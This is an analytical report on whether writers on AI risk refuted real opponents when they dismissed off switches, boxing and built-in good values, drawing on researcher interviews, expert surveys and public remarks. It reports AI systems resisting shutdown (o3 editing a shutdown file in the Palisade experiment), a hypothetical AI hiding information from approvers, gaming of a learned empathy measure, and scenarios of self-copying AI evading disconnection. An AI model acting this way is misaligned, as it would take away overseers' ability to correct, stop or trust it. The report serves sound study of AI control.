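Two of the best-known AI researchers returned to the idea of built-in goodness in August 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Bengio, told the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep AI submissive would fail, because machines much smarter than people would find ways around any control. He accepted the instrumental convergence argument and expected capable systems to seek survival and more power. The only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother, so he proposed giving AI "maternal instincts". He told CNN that he didn't know how to do this technically but thought researchers urgently needed to work on it.

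LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, replied on LinkedIn that Hinton's proposal was a simplified version of what LeCun himself had argued for years. He wanted an architecture that lets AI systems act only to achieve the objectives people give them, subject to hard-wired guardrails. The two most general guardrails would be empathy and submission to humans, with many specific ones below them, such as not running people over. He compared the guardrails to the instincts evolution gave animals.

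The two proposals differ more than LeCun acknowledged. Hinton's machine could overrule people for their own good, as a good mother often refuses what her baby wants, while LeCun's submissive machine would do what people told it. LeCun's machine would be as safe as the people in charge of it, unless its empathy could override their orders, in which case someone would have to decide when.

Hinton's proposal closely resembles Hibbard's from 2001, including the comparison to a mother, and raises the same question of how to turn love into something a machine can compute. LeCun gave a fuller answer, since his guardrails would directly constrain the system's choice of actions, whether or not it had learned good habits. Engineers can also test the rule "Don't run people over". But empathy has to be a term in the calculation too, and if a learned recogniser measures it, the machine may find easy ways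 to score well on the recogniser without showing empathy. In 2019 LeCun said that simple terms in the objective would be enough, and by 2025 he had named two of them but had not said how to write them.

Other critics doubted that anyone should want a machine that mothers people. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, told CNN that Hinton had framed the matter the wrong way, and she called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's chief executive in 2023, thought that people should build cooperative relationships with AI rather than try to instil human values in it. Neither was defending the older refutations.

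Hinton offered maternal instincts as a direction for research, and he doesn't think anyone yet knows how to keep a superintelligence under control. LeCun was much more confident. Among leading researchers, he now comes closest to holding that built-in drives would be enough.

### Training on written accounts of good character

Developers' standard method is now to have models learn from people, and no leading company has built its models around three laws or a smile detector. Developers train a model on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which answers are better. Some also train it on written descriptions of how it should behave. Anthropic, for example, has a constitution that sets out how its Claude models should act and why. Like Davis's proposal, this approach relies on a machine that already understands ordinary moral language, and it also keeps a few firm rules.

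The story of the tanks applies to this method too. If a developer tests a model's character with fictional dilemmas and then trains it on very similar ones, its score will probably rise, but the model may have learned only how to answer that kind of question. A developer who looked only at the score would conclude that the model's character had improved. Tests in situations unlike any in training would give better evidence.

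Even good results there would not show whether the character would last in a system more capable than its developers, which is the case Hibbard and Yudkowsky were arguing about. Yudkowsky's smile-seeking machine would also have passed its tests as long as pleasing its programmers was its only way to get smiles.

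## What machine-learning researchers say when asked

The researchers quoted so far chose to speak or write about dangerous AI, so their remarks can't show how common their opinions were in the field. Two studies questioned a wider group. In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, drew nine statements from 42 of those interviews and asked 111 AI experts how far they agreed. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.)

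### Gates's interviews

According to *Interviews*, the project's web page, Gates picked 92 of the researchers at random from 2021 submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the largest machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Many were early in their careers, and 38 were PhD students. About two-thirds worked only in universities. The critics' charge is about ordinary practitioners like these.

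Each conversation lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates asked the researcher to imagine an AI that runs a company. The owner tells it to maximise profit while trying not to exploit people, run out of money or cause side effects. Engineers find it hard to turn wishes like these into something a machine can optimise, and Gates suggested that this might remain hard. Gates then asked the first of two probe questions, which was what the researcher thought of the argument that "highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers ...", and that this is dangerous. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) gives the question in full.

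In the second question, the AI chief executive notices that some of its plans fail because people shut it down, so it makes sure they don't. If a plan needs human approval, it might write a memo that leaves out awkward information. Gates pointed out that nobody had given this AI a survival instinct. The researcher then had to assess the argument that highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to ensure "that they are not shut off or limited in pursuing their goals", and that this too is dangerous.

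| Argument | Called it valid at some point | Answered but never called it valid | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment (first question) | 55 | 40 | 2 |
| Instrumental incentives (second question) | 55 | 36 | 6 |

Among those who answered, 58% accepted the alignment argument at some point and 60% accepted the instrumental one. Of the 68 university researchers who answered both questions, 44% accepted both arguments.

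Gates counted researchers as accepting an argument if they called it valid at some point, but people often change their minds in an hour's conversation. Of the 95 researchers, 58 called the alignment argument invalid at some point and only 40 never called it valid, so at least 18 must have said both. If Gates had instead counted everyone who ever rejected the argument as a sceptic, at most 37 researchers, or 39%, would have counted as accepting it. For the instrumental argument, the share would drop to at most 44%. Whether a majority agreed with the risk writers therefore depends on the coding rule, and the safest reading is that the researchers were divided.

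The labels are also rough. One person who had not conducted the interviews read the transcripts and labelled most of the answers. Gates helped and occasionally made corrections, but did not check every label. The labeller could see who had said what, and Gates did not ask every researcher every question. Readers can check some of this in the anonymised transcripts that 83 of the researchers let Gates share.

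The setting may also have encouraged agreement. Gates, who was openly sympathetic to the arguments, presented the case for worry before asking for an opinion. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, which introduced the first 11 transcripts, Gates said those interviewees were paid and that coming across as friendly had probably helped. A researcher who thought the argument silly might have said so more politely in an interview than in a Facebook thread.

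### The objections they raised

The most common objections to the alignment argument were these:

- Researchers will solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI.
- Humans have alignment problems with one another too, and society copes.
- Developers will test AI systems, catch the faults and add safeguards before releasing them.
- Designers will not choose an objective that causes the problem.
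- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

The first covers very mixed replies. Researchers most often answered the instrumental argument by saying that designers would not write an objective that gave the machine such incentives, or that human or AI overseers would prevent trouble.

Neither list includes unplugging the machine or sealing it in a box. The reply about objectives comes closest to one of the simple proposals, since it relies on building in good behaviour. LeCun had made the same argument in 2019. The reply about testing resembles Minsky's doubt that anyone would deploy an AI widely before testing it. These researchers mostly described several things they expected competent developers to do, and they seem to have been relying on those measures together rather than claiming that one would be enough.

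The simple proposals may still have been present under other names. A researcher who relied on oversight was probably assuming some kind of off switch, because an overseer who spots a dangerous machine has to be able to stop it. Someone who relied on testing before release was assuming that the test environment would contain the machine. The short tags don't record these assumptions.

The second question also discouraged researchers from answering "just turn it off", because it described a machine that takes steps to avoid being shut off. A better test would have been to ask how people should deal with a misbehaving AI before mentioning that it might resist. Without that question, the interviews can show which objections researchers raised after hearing the standard refutation, but not what they believed beforehand.

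Many of the researchers interviewed may not have had settled views on AI risk. Gates wrote in a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* that most of the conference authors hadn't thought much about the future more than 50 years ahead or heard of AI alignment. The comment was a reply to a reader who had concluded from the first transcripts that AI researchers were well aware of the arguments about risk. The five researchers chosen individually had thought unusually hard about the subject. Across all 97 interviews, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment. Some of the objections were probably first reactions, so they are good evidence of what first occurs to a machine-learning researcher but weaker evidence of settled opinion.

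Of the 97 researchers, 73 said at some point that people would eventually build AI with very general abilities, but only about a third of those 73 expected it within 50 years. Researchers who thought it would never happen were more likely to reject the alignment argument.

Gates found that researchers were slightly more likely to accept the arguments if they had already heard of AI safety or alignment, if they were at a higher-ranked university, or if they had a higher h-index, a measure of how many well-cited papers someone has written. These links are weak, and Gates made a great many comparisons without adjusting for the chance that some links would appear by luck. They still count against the idea that the field's most successful researchers were the ones who rejected the arguments.

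Gates and Lukas Trötzmüller later turned the objections into an interactive guide, which they introduced in *AI safety arguments*. The guide's chapters cover when generally capable AI might arrive, the alignment problem, instrumental incentives, ways AI could be dangerous, and work on safety. A reader who disagrees with a chapter's main argument can choose an objection and read a reply. Gates and Trötzmüller took most of the objections directly from the interviews, so in this case at least, people worried about AI risk collected their opponents' views before answering them.

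### Field's survey

Field's survey included a statement about the off switch, "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", but none about boxing. Field used Anthropic's Claude to pick out the main objections in 42 of Gates's interviews, then reworded the top nine as statements that people could rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

Switching off made the top nine, which is a little surprising because it was not among the most common objections when Gates's team tagged all 97 interviews. Claude may have grouped the replies differently, for example by counting some remarks about human oversight as remarks about switching off. The final wording also nearly repeats the off-switch entry in Yampolskiy's 2021 list of objections, which Field used to sort the statements into categories. The statement is therefore partly the work of people who study scepticism, and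 no one can tell how many of the 42 researchers said anything like it.

Participants rated the statements before and after reading a short passage. The scores below are each profession's average before the reading.

| Statement | Agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
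| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

About a third of these experts agreed that people can always turn AI off. Academics and industry staff leaned slightly towards disagreeing on average, with scores just below the neutral 3. Safety researchers rejected the statement almost completely.

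People who agreed with the statement about switching off also tended to agree that future AIs will be tools and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this set of beliefs the "AI as a controllable tool" perspective. People who held this view usually wanted powerful AI sooner. Those who wanted it built soon rated the off-switch statement 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who never wanted it built, who were only about 7% of the sample.

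### How uncertain the 35% is

If the participants were a random sample of AI experts, the usual 95% confidence interval for the share who agree would be

0.35 ± 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65 / *n*),

where *n* is the number of people who answered. With *n* = 111 this gives about 26% to 44%.

The true *n* was probably smaller. All nine averages for safety researchers are whole numbers divided by seven, such as 9/7 for the off switch, which suggests that only seven of the ten safety researchers in the survey rated the statements. The correlations between statements that Field reports, and their significance levels, fit a total of about 82 people. With *n* = 82, the interval widens slightly to about 25–45%.

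Seven people are also too few to represent safety researchers in general, and most of those in the sample came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge. Their scores add up to 9, so at least five must have been 1 and none can have been higher than 3, which means that nobody in the group agreed with the statement. The industry averages are consistent with 14 respondents. If their answers varied as much as those of the whole sample, the gap of 0.22 between industry and academia is far too small to show a real difference.

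The larger problem is that the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly NeurIPS authors, and estimates that about 10% responded. The confidence interval doesn't account for the other 979. If 20% of them would have agreed with the off-switch statement, the figure for everyone would be about 22%, and if half would have agreed, about 48%. People interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, which would make 35% too low, but people with strong objections may have been too, which would make it too high.

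So we can't tell from the survey whether a quarter or a half of AI experts would agree with the statement. For the critics' charge to be true, though, the share would have to be much lower. Even if everyone who didn't reply disagreed, more than two dozen people with training or experience in machine learning would still have agreed.

### Familiarity with safety research

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems that are becoming more capable than them. Among participants who said they knew at least a fair amount about it, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

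The gap is based on very few people. About 23% of the sample knew scalable oversight that well, which is around 20 of the 82 people who seem to have rated the statements. Fifteen percent of 20 is three people. Allowing for chance, the real gap could be from about 6 to 46 percentage points.

The safety researchers also account for part of the gap. They knew this literature best, and none of them agreed with the statement. If all seven were in the well-informed group, three of the other 13 in that group agreed, or 23%. Excluding the safety researchers would then shrink the gap from 26 points to 18, which could easily be due to chance with so few people.

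Even a solid gap would have more than one explanation. Learning about the research might persuade people that an off switch is unreliable, or people who already distrusted the off switch might be more likely to learn about the research, since people tend to read about dangers that worry them. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Field misstates the paper's best-known figure on familiarity in the abstract, writing that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" instrumental convergence, the thesis behind the standard refutation of the off switch. According to the body of the paper, 21% knew the thesis well or knew a fair amount about it, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The other 37% therefore knew at least a little about it, and the share who had heard of it must be higher than that. The abstract's wording makes it sound as if about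 four in five experts had never met the argument that risk writers rely on.

Many researchers accepted its conclusion without knowing the name. Half the sample agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is a stronger claim than Bostrom's.

### Is agreement a proposal?

Ticking "agree" takes very little effort. The participants didn't write the sentence, explain how the switch would work or put their names to it. By the test used here, an anonymous tick is closer to an answer in an opinion poll than to a research proposal, even when it comes from an expert.

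The statement is also vague about which machines it covers. Field defined artificial general intelligence for the survey as AI that does science, engineering and mathematics better than the best human scientists, but the statement refers only to "our AIs". A participant could have been thinking of a chatbot or a warehouse robot, and for most such systems the statement was roughly true. Agreement with it was linked to the belief that future AIs will be tools, which suggests that many who agreed had such systems in mind. In the terms used for Kaku and LeCun, they may have meant that a switch is adequate for foreseeable systems. But "always" and "just" suggest a stronger claim, which some participants may well have meant.

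Some of those who agreed about the off switch also took the danger seriously. Since 35% agreed about the switch and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at least 12% must have agreed with both, or about a third of those who trusted the switch. They could have been worried about criminals using AI, or have wanted a switch as one safeguard among others.

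People can also raise shutdown as an objection without proposing it as a safety measure. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes the idea that people could shut down misbehaving AI agents as a "natural objection" to worries about existential risk. The paper argues that the usual replies, both informal and mathematical, need substantial extra assumptions and evidence before they support those worries. Someone who raises this objection is asking risk writers to show that a machine would resist shutdown, and doesn't have to design a switch. Some of the people who agreed with Field's statement may have meant only that nobody had yet given them a good reason to doubt it.

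Given these doubts, the survey does not quite refute the hollow-man charge. About 29 of the 82 people agreed with the off-switch statement. Even if only one in ten of them was thinking of a superintelligence and meant that a switch would be enough, that would be about three experts, but the survey can't identify them. The survey is much stronger evidence against the broader claim that everyone in the field already knew not to trust an off switch.

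One participant, asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk from AI, wrote "AIs can be turned off if they behave badly". This person evidently thought that other people believed it. But the answer nearly repeats the statement on the questionnaire, so the survey may have given the participant the idea.

None of the studies described here asked a question specific enough to settle the matter. The question would have to state both what the AI can do and how much an off switch is supposed to help. For example, a survey could describe an AI that is better than people at almost every task and ask whether an off switch would be enough to keep it safe, would help alongside other measures, or would be useless.

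### Larger and newer surveys

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues used a much larger sample in *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026). They wrote to 99,516 people who had recently published AI papers in June and July 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. Their reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started the survey, but only 5.3% of those invited finished it. Despite its size, the sample may still be skewed by who chose to answer.

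In this sample, 87% of researchers thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. O'Donovan and colleagues also asked them what one thing worried them most. Of the 3,718 who answered, 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control, and one wrote, "Nothing, it's just a software." The most common answer was malicious use, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

The 3% figure depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues categorised the answers. They counted advanced AI, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment separately. Adding these to existential risk and to alignment and control gives at most 12%, since one answer could fall into several categories. Still, few researchers brought up runaway AI unprompted, and none of the survey's reported questions was about switching AI off, boxing it or giving it good values.

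Researchers respond differently when someone presents the argument to them first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, summarised Russell's version of the alignment problem, in which a machine does what people ask for rather than what they want. Of those who then gave an opinion, 41% called it a very important problem and another 13% put it among the most important in the field. A majority, 57%, thought it harder than other problems in AI, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today.

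O'Donovan and colleagues criticise Grace's survey for its framing and note that the organisation behind it focuses on existential risk. Their own question can understate concern, because a person can take a risk very seriously and still name something else as the biggest worry. Together, the two surveys suggest that most researchers will agree the alignment problem is important when someone describes it, but that few think of it unprompted. The off switch seems to follow a similar pattern. A third of Field's sample endorsed it when they saw it in print, but it was not among the objections that Gates's interviewees raised most often.

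The newest study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), covers a more specific danger. It draws on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers, including 11 current or former research scientists at leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The sample was far from random, since only 25 of the 182 people invited took part and ten participants came through personal contacts or recommendations.

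Field and colleagues asked participants what should be done about it. They split over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a big response from developers or governments if an AI crossed them. A red line could lead to a shutdown, but the participants' doubts were about who would define the threshold, who would check that companies obeyed it, and whether it would come too early or too late. One researcher at a leading company said it would be "a nightmare" to verify. Almost all favoured making companies more transparent, for example by having them report how far they had automated their own research. The participants' most frequent suggestions included keeping meaningful human oversight, but did not include unplugging the machine, confining it or giving it a set of rules.

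The interviews also suggest one reason the simple proposals so rarely appear in print. University researchers told Field and colleagues that their peers rarely discussed an intelligence explosion, and one said that anyone who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". At the leading companies, people discussed it regularly and their managers encouraged them to. An academic who privately thought an off switch would be enough would have had little reason to write a paper saying so, because that would have meant first treating superintelligence as a serious possibility.

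## What public figures, officials and the public have said

Interviewers and audiences ask politicians, executives and television scientists about AI, including those who have not studied it. Under this report's test, their answers can be evidence that a simple proposal was circulating, but not that experts believed it. Several of the best-known remarks were jokes or were about something else.

### Obama and the power cord

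President Barack Obama guest-edited the November 2016 issue of *Wired*, for which he discussed AI with Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab. According to MIT News, the magazine published the conversation online on October 12. The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, reproduced the part about superintelligence.

Scott Dadich, the magazine's editor, asked Obama about a worry he associated with Elon Musk and Bostrom, that AI might outpace people's ability to understand it. Obama replied that a more immediate problem was that a specialised program might learn to make so much money on the stock exchange that it brought the market down, or to steal nuclear codes and launch missiles. He told his national security team not to worry as much "yet" about machines taking over the world, but to worry about hostile people breaking into computer systems.

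Ito then said that general AI would need a dozen or two breakthroughs and that people could watch for them. Obama replied that "you just have to have somebody close to the power cord", and laughed. He added that when you see it about to happen, "you gotta yank that electricity out of the ...". Ito moved on, and nobody mentioned the cord again in that exchange.

Taken literally, this comes close to claiming that the fix would be enough, because "just" suggests that people need no other protection. But the magazine included the laugh in the printed text, and Obama's serious answers were about cybersecurity and international agreements. Crosbie reported for the news site Inverse that Obama also thought a machine takeover was a "reasonably long way away". The remark shows that the idea was familiar enough in 2016 for a president to joke about it.

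Ito was serious, though, about being able to see general AI coming. The joke also depends on this, since somebody has to know when to pull the cord. Wiener had doubted in 1960 that people would know in time. A risk writer would answer this conversation more fairly by questioning Ito's confidence about the warning signs than by explaining why a machine might stop people from pulling the cord.

### Tyson's change of mind

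The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who directs the planetarium at the American Museum of Natural History and chairs the museum's annual Asimov memorial debate, is reputed to have said that people could simply unplug a dangerous AI. As with Kaku's chip, the remark is hard to assess without its exact words and context. Tyson's documented remarks give other reasons for calm about AI.

At the American Museum of Natural History's *2018 Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate*, Neil deGrasse Tyson said his deepest doubt about the frightening scenarios was that nobody understands human consciousness, so nobody can simply assert that a clever enough computer will become conscious. Michael Wellman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, replied during the debate that consciousness may not matter, because people would have to deal with a machine that could do every job as well as they could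 whether or not it was conscious. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from AI, agreed with Wellman.

InformationWeek's *DOS Won’t Hunt* reports a conference keynote in which Tyson accepted the need for some checks on AI but dismissed the idea of machine overlords. By March 2026 he was much more worried. Closing that year's museum debate, he said he had to agree with Soares, a panelist, about AI that surpasses human intelligence. According to the transcript in the American Museum of Natural History's *Isaac Asimov Memorial Debate Videos* (2026), he described that branch of AI as "lethal", said nobody should build it, and called for a treaty. He cited the Cold War as a model, saying the prospect of everyone dying had led governments to negotiate.

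A person who trusted an off switch would have less need for such a treaty, but Tyson didn't mention a switch in his closing remarks. His case is good evidence that a prominent doubter became alarmed, but it does little to show that anyone relied on being able to unplug an AI.

### Schmidt on containing a superintelligence

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made a much stronger claim in the same debate. He defined superintelligence as intelligence greater than the sum of what humans can do, and said there was plenty of evidence that "it can be contained and it can be driven". He was serious, since he was arguing with Soares, but he didn't describe the evidence.

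Schmidt may have used "contained" to mean a sealed environment, or only that people could keep the machine within limits. He said more specifically that "there will be AI that controls AI", which resembles the specialised defender LeCun had proposed in 2019. Schmidt also expected serious regulation once systems began to improve themselves, and wanted people to stop and regulate any AI that human values had not shaped. Like LeCun, he was confident that a collection of measures would be adequate even against a superintelligence. An executive's statements are weaker evidence than a researcher's, but Schmidt ran the company that bought the AI laboratory DeepMind, so he can't be dismissed as an outsider who had never thought about the problem.

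Schmidt weakened his own case by saying that models develop new abilities that nobody knows how to test for, so companies must correct some faults after release. Soares replied that this is fine while the machines are much less intelligent than people. This answers Schmidt's actual claim well, because people guarding a machine can't know whether their precautions are strong enough if they don't know what it can do.

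Other lines from the debate are misleading when quoted alone. Schmidt predicted that by 2030 everyone would have an AI assistant, and told the audience that "you can turn it off if you don't like it". He was talking about a helper that does a physicist's thinking overnight. The transcript also credits Schmidt with recalling years of hearing that no one would be "dumb enough" to put a powerful AI on the internet. The speaker is almost certainly Soares, who has long argued with people who say this.

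In the 2018 debate, Helen Greiner, a co-founder of iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, said that "if it gets uppity, you just give it a whack", but she was describing how people lose their fear of a robot once they see a Roomba. She was serious when she discussed Asimov's laws. People often asked whether she was putting them into her robots, and she called them great as a literary device but harder to program. She expected robots to be safe for commercial reasons, because customers would return a dangerous one or sue its maker. Returns and lawsuits give companies a strong reason to make safe vacuum cleaners, but they are only possible if customers and courts survive the first serious failure.

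### A question from British officials

In *Can't we just unplug it?*, the AI safety researcher Oliver Sourbut describes a visit to Britain's foreign ministry, the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. One of the officials' main questions was "If it gets too dangerous, can we just unplug it?" Sourbut found them curious rather than argumentative, and they worked out parts of the answer themselves. On the scale used here, their remark counts as a sincere question, not as a joke or as support for the off switch.

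Sourbut's first thought was to explain instrumental convergence, but he mostly discussed what makes any system hard to shut down, whatever its motives. He listed six properties, and argued that enough of any one of them could be sufficient:

| Property | Why it makes unplugging harder | Who has the clearest reason to add it |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system becomes powerful before people can react | Developers |
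| Imperceptibility | People don't notice its power or the harm it will do | The AI |
| Robustness | Spare parts and copies keep it going when one machine fails | Developers |
| Dependence | Shutting it down hurts people who rely on it, and they object | Developers |
| Defence | Weapons, hacking, propaganda or legal protection deter anyone who tries | The AI |
| Expansionism | It spreads or copies itself faster than people can remove it | The AI |

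Robustness is the least familiar of these in the debate over off switches. Software engineers try to avoid any single point of failure, a part whose loss would stop the whole system. Sourbut says they explicitly plan for someone pulling the power supply on some of their machines. So a company that wants a reliable product has a commercial reason to make it hard to unplug, even if the AI is indifferent to being switched off. The company can still build a command that shuts down every copy, but someone has to design and protect it.

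Sourbut expected dependence to cause trouble first, partly because people become emotionally attached to AI systems. He also pointed out that the officials' question used "we", but the people who want to unplug a system and the people who benefit from it may not agree.

### What the public expects

Pollsters have often asked people whether AI worries them, but no widely reported poll from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked the public directly whether people could shut down an AI more capable than they are. Answers about worry don't show what people believe about this. One person may be calm because she thinks people could unplug the AI, and another because he thinks superintelligence is centuries away. A third may be worried because she thinks a switch would work but nobody would dare to use it.

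The remaining evidence is anecdotal. During questions at the 2018 museum debate, an audience member asked whether it would be murder to pull the plug on an intelligent machine that was trying to kill you. The questioner assumed that pulling the plug would work. Tegmark answered the moral question by comparing the case to police stopping a human attacker, and didn't challenge the assumption. He had earlier told the audience that people often asked him why a machine smarter than humans couldn't just work out morality for itself, so some people also hoped that intelligence would bring goodness.

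Beginners on internet forums about AI risk sometimes go further and propose unplugging the AI as a solution. One suggested that people should never create anything they can't destroy much more easily than they made it, and that pulling the plug would then immediately solve any problem with an AI. This beginner thought a machine that could avoid being unplugged was about as hard to build as a human who could survive losing all their blood. Someone replied that a person facing that threat would try to stop the attacker from drawing the blood.

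The beginner was sincere and came close to claiming that pulling the plug would be enough, so at least one member of the public held the view that risk writers refute. One newcomer on a specialist forum can't show how common the view is, because people who already find the idea unconvincing, or who have never thought about it, have no reason to start such a discussion.

### Coxon's answer and the coverage of autumn 2026

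The question reached a large audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His farewell post had more than 90 million views in a day, according to *“We’ll just unplug it” isn’t a plan* (Komando, 2026).

Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, wrote that outsiders following the alarm about AI tend to wonder why people can't simply unplug it, and reported the answer Coxon gave CBS News. He said an AI is only code, so it could copy itself to other computers and keep running there after people disconnected the first one. He said it might make 10,000 cooperating copies, and if people disconnected half of them, the rest would keep running and multiply.

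To eliminate the copies, people must disconnect them faster than they multiply. Suppose there are 10,000 copies and their number doubles between one round of disconnections and the next. If people disconnect half each time, the surviving 5,000 become 10,000 again. If people disconnect 90%, the total falls to 2,000 before the next round, then to 400, and the sixth round should remove the last few. In general, if each surviving copy makes *g* new ones between rounds, people must disconnect more than *g*/(1 + *g*) of the copies each time to reduce their number. A large model needs powerful computers, which limits *g*, but copies that hide well reduce the share that people can find.

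Coxon was describing a future superintelligence and said that present systems did not pose this danger. Exame blurred the difference when it wrote that, according to him, an off button practically doesn't exist in the real world. It also cited the escape of OpenAI's agents that July as a precedent, noting that nobody had stopped them with a button and that people had reacted only afterward. The escape shows how late people may notice a problem, but not that a switch would have failed once they noticed.

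Kim Komando, an American broadcaster who gives consumer advice about technology, told her general audience about an experiment by the research group Palisade. Palisade gave AI models a series of simple maths problems and warned them after the third that asking for the next would shut the computer down. The models had access to the file that controlled the shutdown. OpenAI's o3 rewrote the file in 7 of 100 runs even when instructed to allow the shutdown. Models from Google, Anthropic and xAI allowed it every time under the same instructions.

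A switch that works 93% of the time is useful as one layer of protection, but it would be alarming to rely on it alone. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one failure in ten would be about 52%. But o3 could edit the file only because the researchers had given it access, so the result is a reason both to distrust the controls and to keep them out of a model's reach.

Prominent people who dismissed the warnings that month did not argue, in the remarks these articles reported, that an AI could simply be unplugged. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, complained of a "doom loop", and Musk called the affair a "setup". Exame reported that President Donald Trump had dismissed any concern, without giving his reasons. Explaining why unplugging might fail would not answer any of them. Coxon thought that people outside technology often grasped the danger faster than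 specialists did, which is a reason not to assume that most of the public believes an off switch would be enough.

### Answering the public without creating a straw man

Writers who correct a belief their readers hold are not attacking a straw man, even if experts know better. This is clearer in Sourbut's case, because the officials had asked him the question. Their understanding matters because governments decide whether to prepare for a shutdown, and they may not if they assume that unplugging will be easy.

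A writer makes a mistake by using the answer to one group's belief against people who don't hold it. Suppose Komando had explained why unplugging isn't a plan and then concluded that LeCun was wrong about AI risk. Her explanation might still have been correct, but she would have turned the lay belief into a weak man, since LeCun's case doesn't depend on being able to unplug AI. Critics can make a similar mistake if they read an article written for a radio audience and object that no serious researcher holds the view it refutes.

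Many books and talks about AI risk address both groups at once, and phrases such as "sceptics say" don't make clear which one the writer means. Naming the group would prevent most of the confusion. A writer can also misrepresent the public directly, by reporting the British officials' question as a belief or Obama's joke as a policy. That would distort what they said even if millions of other people sincerely believe that pulling the plug would work.

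## Whether the refutations answered real opponents and their best case

Russell wrote *Human Compatible* (2019) for a general audience but also hoped to persuade AI specialists to rethink their basic assumptions. A writer who hopes to persuade specialists should answer views that specialists hold, in the form they hold them.

### Whom the main texts name

Russell devotes a chapter to the objections technical audiences raise when he describes the risks. Some people deny the problem, some accept it but recommend doing nothing, and some offer an instant solution beginning "can't we just". He lists five of these: switch the machine off, put it in a box, work in human–machine teams, merge with the machines, and avoid giving them human goals.

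In this chapter he names no sceptic for the off switch or boxing, the two proposals that critics most often call invented. For the off switch he names only Turing, and for boxing he mentions only the AI safety community. He does name people for other arguments. He quotes Etzioni on Luddites, the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng on overpopulation on Mars, and Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg on safer cars. He illustrates human–machine teams with David Kenny, then a vice president at IBM, and merging with machines with the futurist Ray Kurzweil and Musk. He attributes the idea of leaving out dangerous drives to LeCun and Pinker.

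Russell also deliberately withholds some names. He lists five arguments that he thinks their authors might wish to retract, such as the argument that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and have not taken over the world. He says the authors are all well-known AI researchers. Withholding their names was kind, but it prevents readers from checking what they said. None of the five arguments proposes a simple fix, so the missing names don't include anyone who relied on switching an AI off or confining it.

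In his book, Russell wrote that the off switch is often the first thing that comes to mind when people, including himself, look for an easy way out. That could be true even if nobody had seriously proposed it as a fix. In the magazine article drawn from the book, he called it perhaps the most common response among AI researchers, which is a factual claim about a profession, but he gave no figures for it. Field's later survey supports a weaker claim, since about a third of the experts agreed that people can always turn AI off.

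Russell could have named Davis as a real opponent. Davis had confidently defended a hidden off switch in a leading AI journal four years before Russell's book, in his review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom's book mostly examines methods of control, including boxing and built-in values, and spends little time on particular people who trusted them. Hendrycks and colleagues answer 12 common questions, including three about shutdown, Asimov's laws and moral machines. They don't name anyone who holds the views behind those three. They mention Asimov, but point out that he knew his laws were flawed. On their companion website, Yudkowsky and Soares present the off switch and the box as readers' questions.

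| Proposal | Russell's book | Hendrycks and colleagues | Yudkowsky and his institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch it off | Turing, who had little faith in it | Nobody | A reader's question |
| Keep it in a box | The AI safety community | Not among the questions | Nathan Russell and McFadzean |
| Give it fixed rules | Not on the list | Asimov | Asimov, "perhaps unfairly" |
| Give it a benevolent goal | Not on the list | Not among the questions | Hibbard |
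| Leave out dangerous drives | LeCun and Pinker | Nobody | Not a main target |
| Expect intelligence to bring goodness | Brooks, as a critic of the orthogonality thesis | Nobody | Davis, in part, and Yudkowsky's younger self |

The risk writers name the most opponents when they refute the various forms of built-in good behaviour. Researchers also made the strongest published claims for these fixes, so the number of opponents named for each fix roughly matches the published evidence.

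### How Russell answered the people he named

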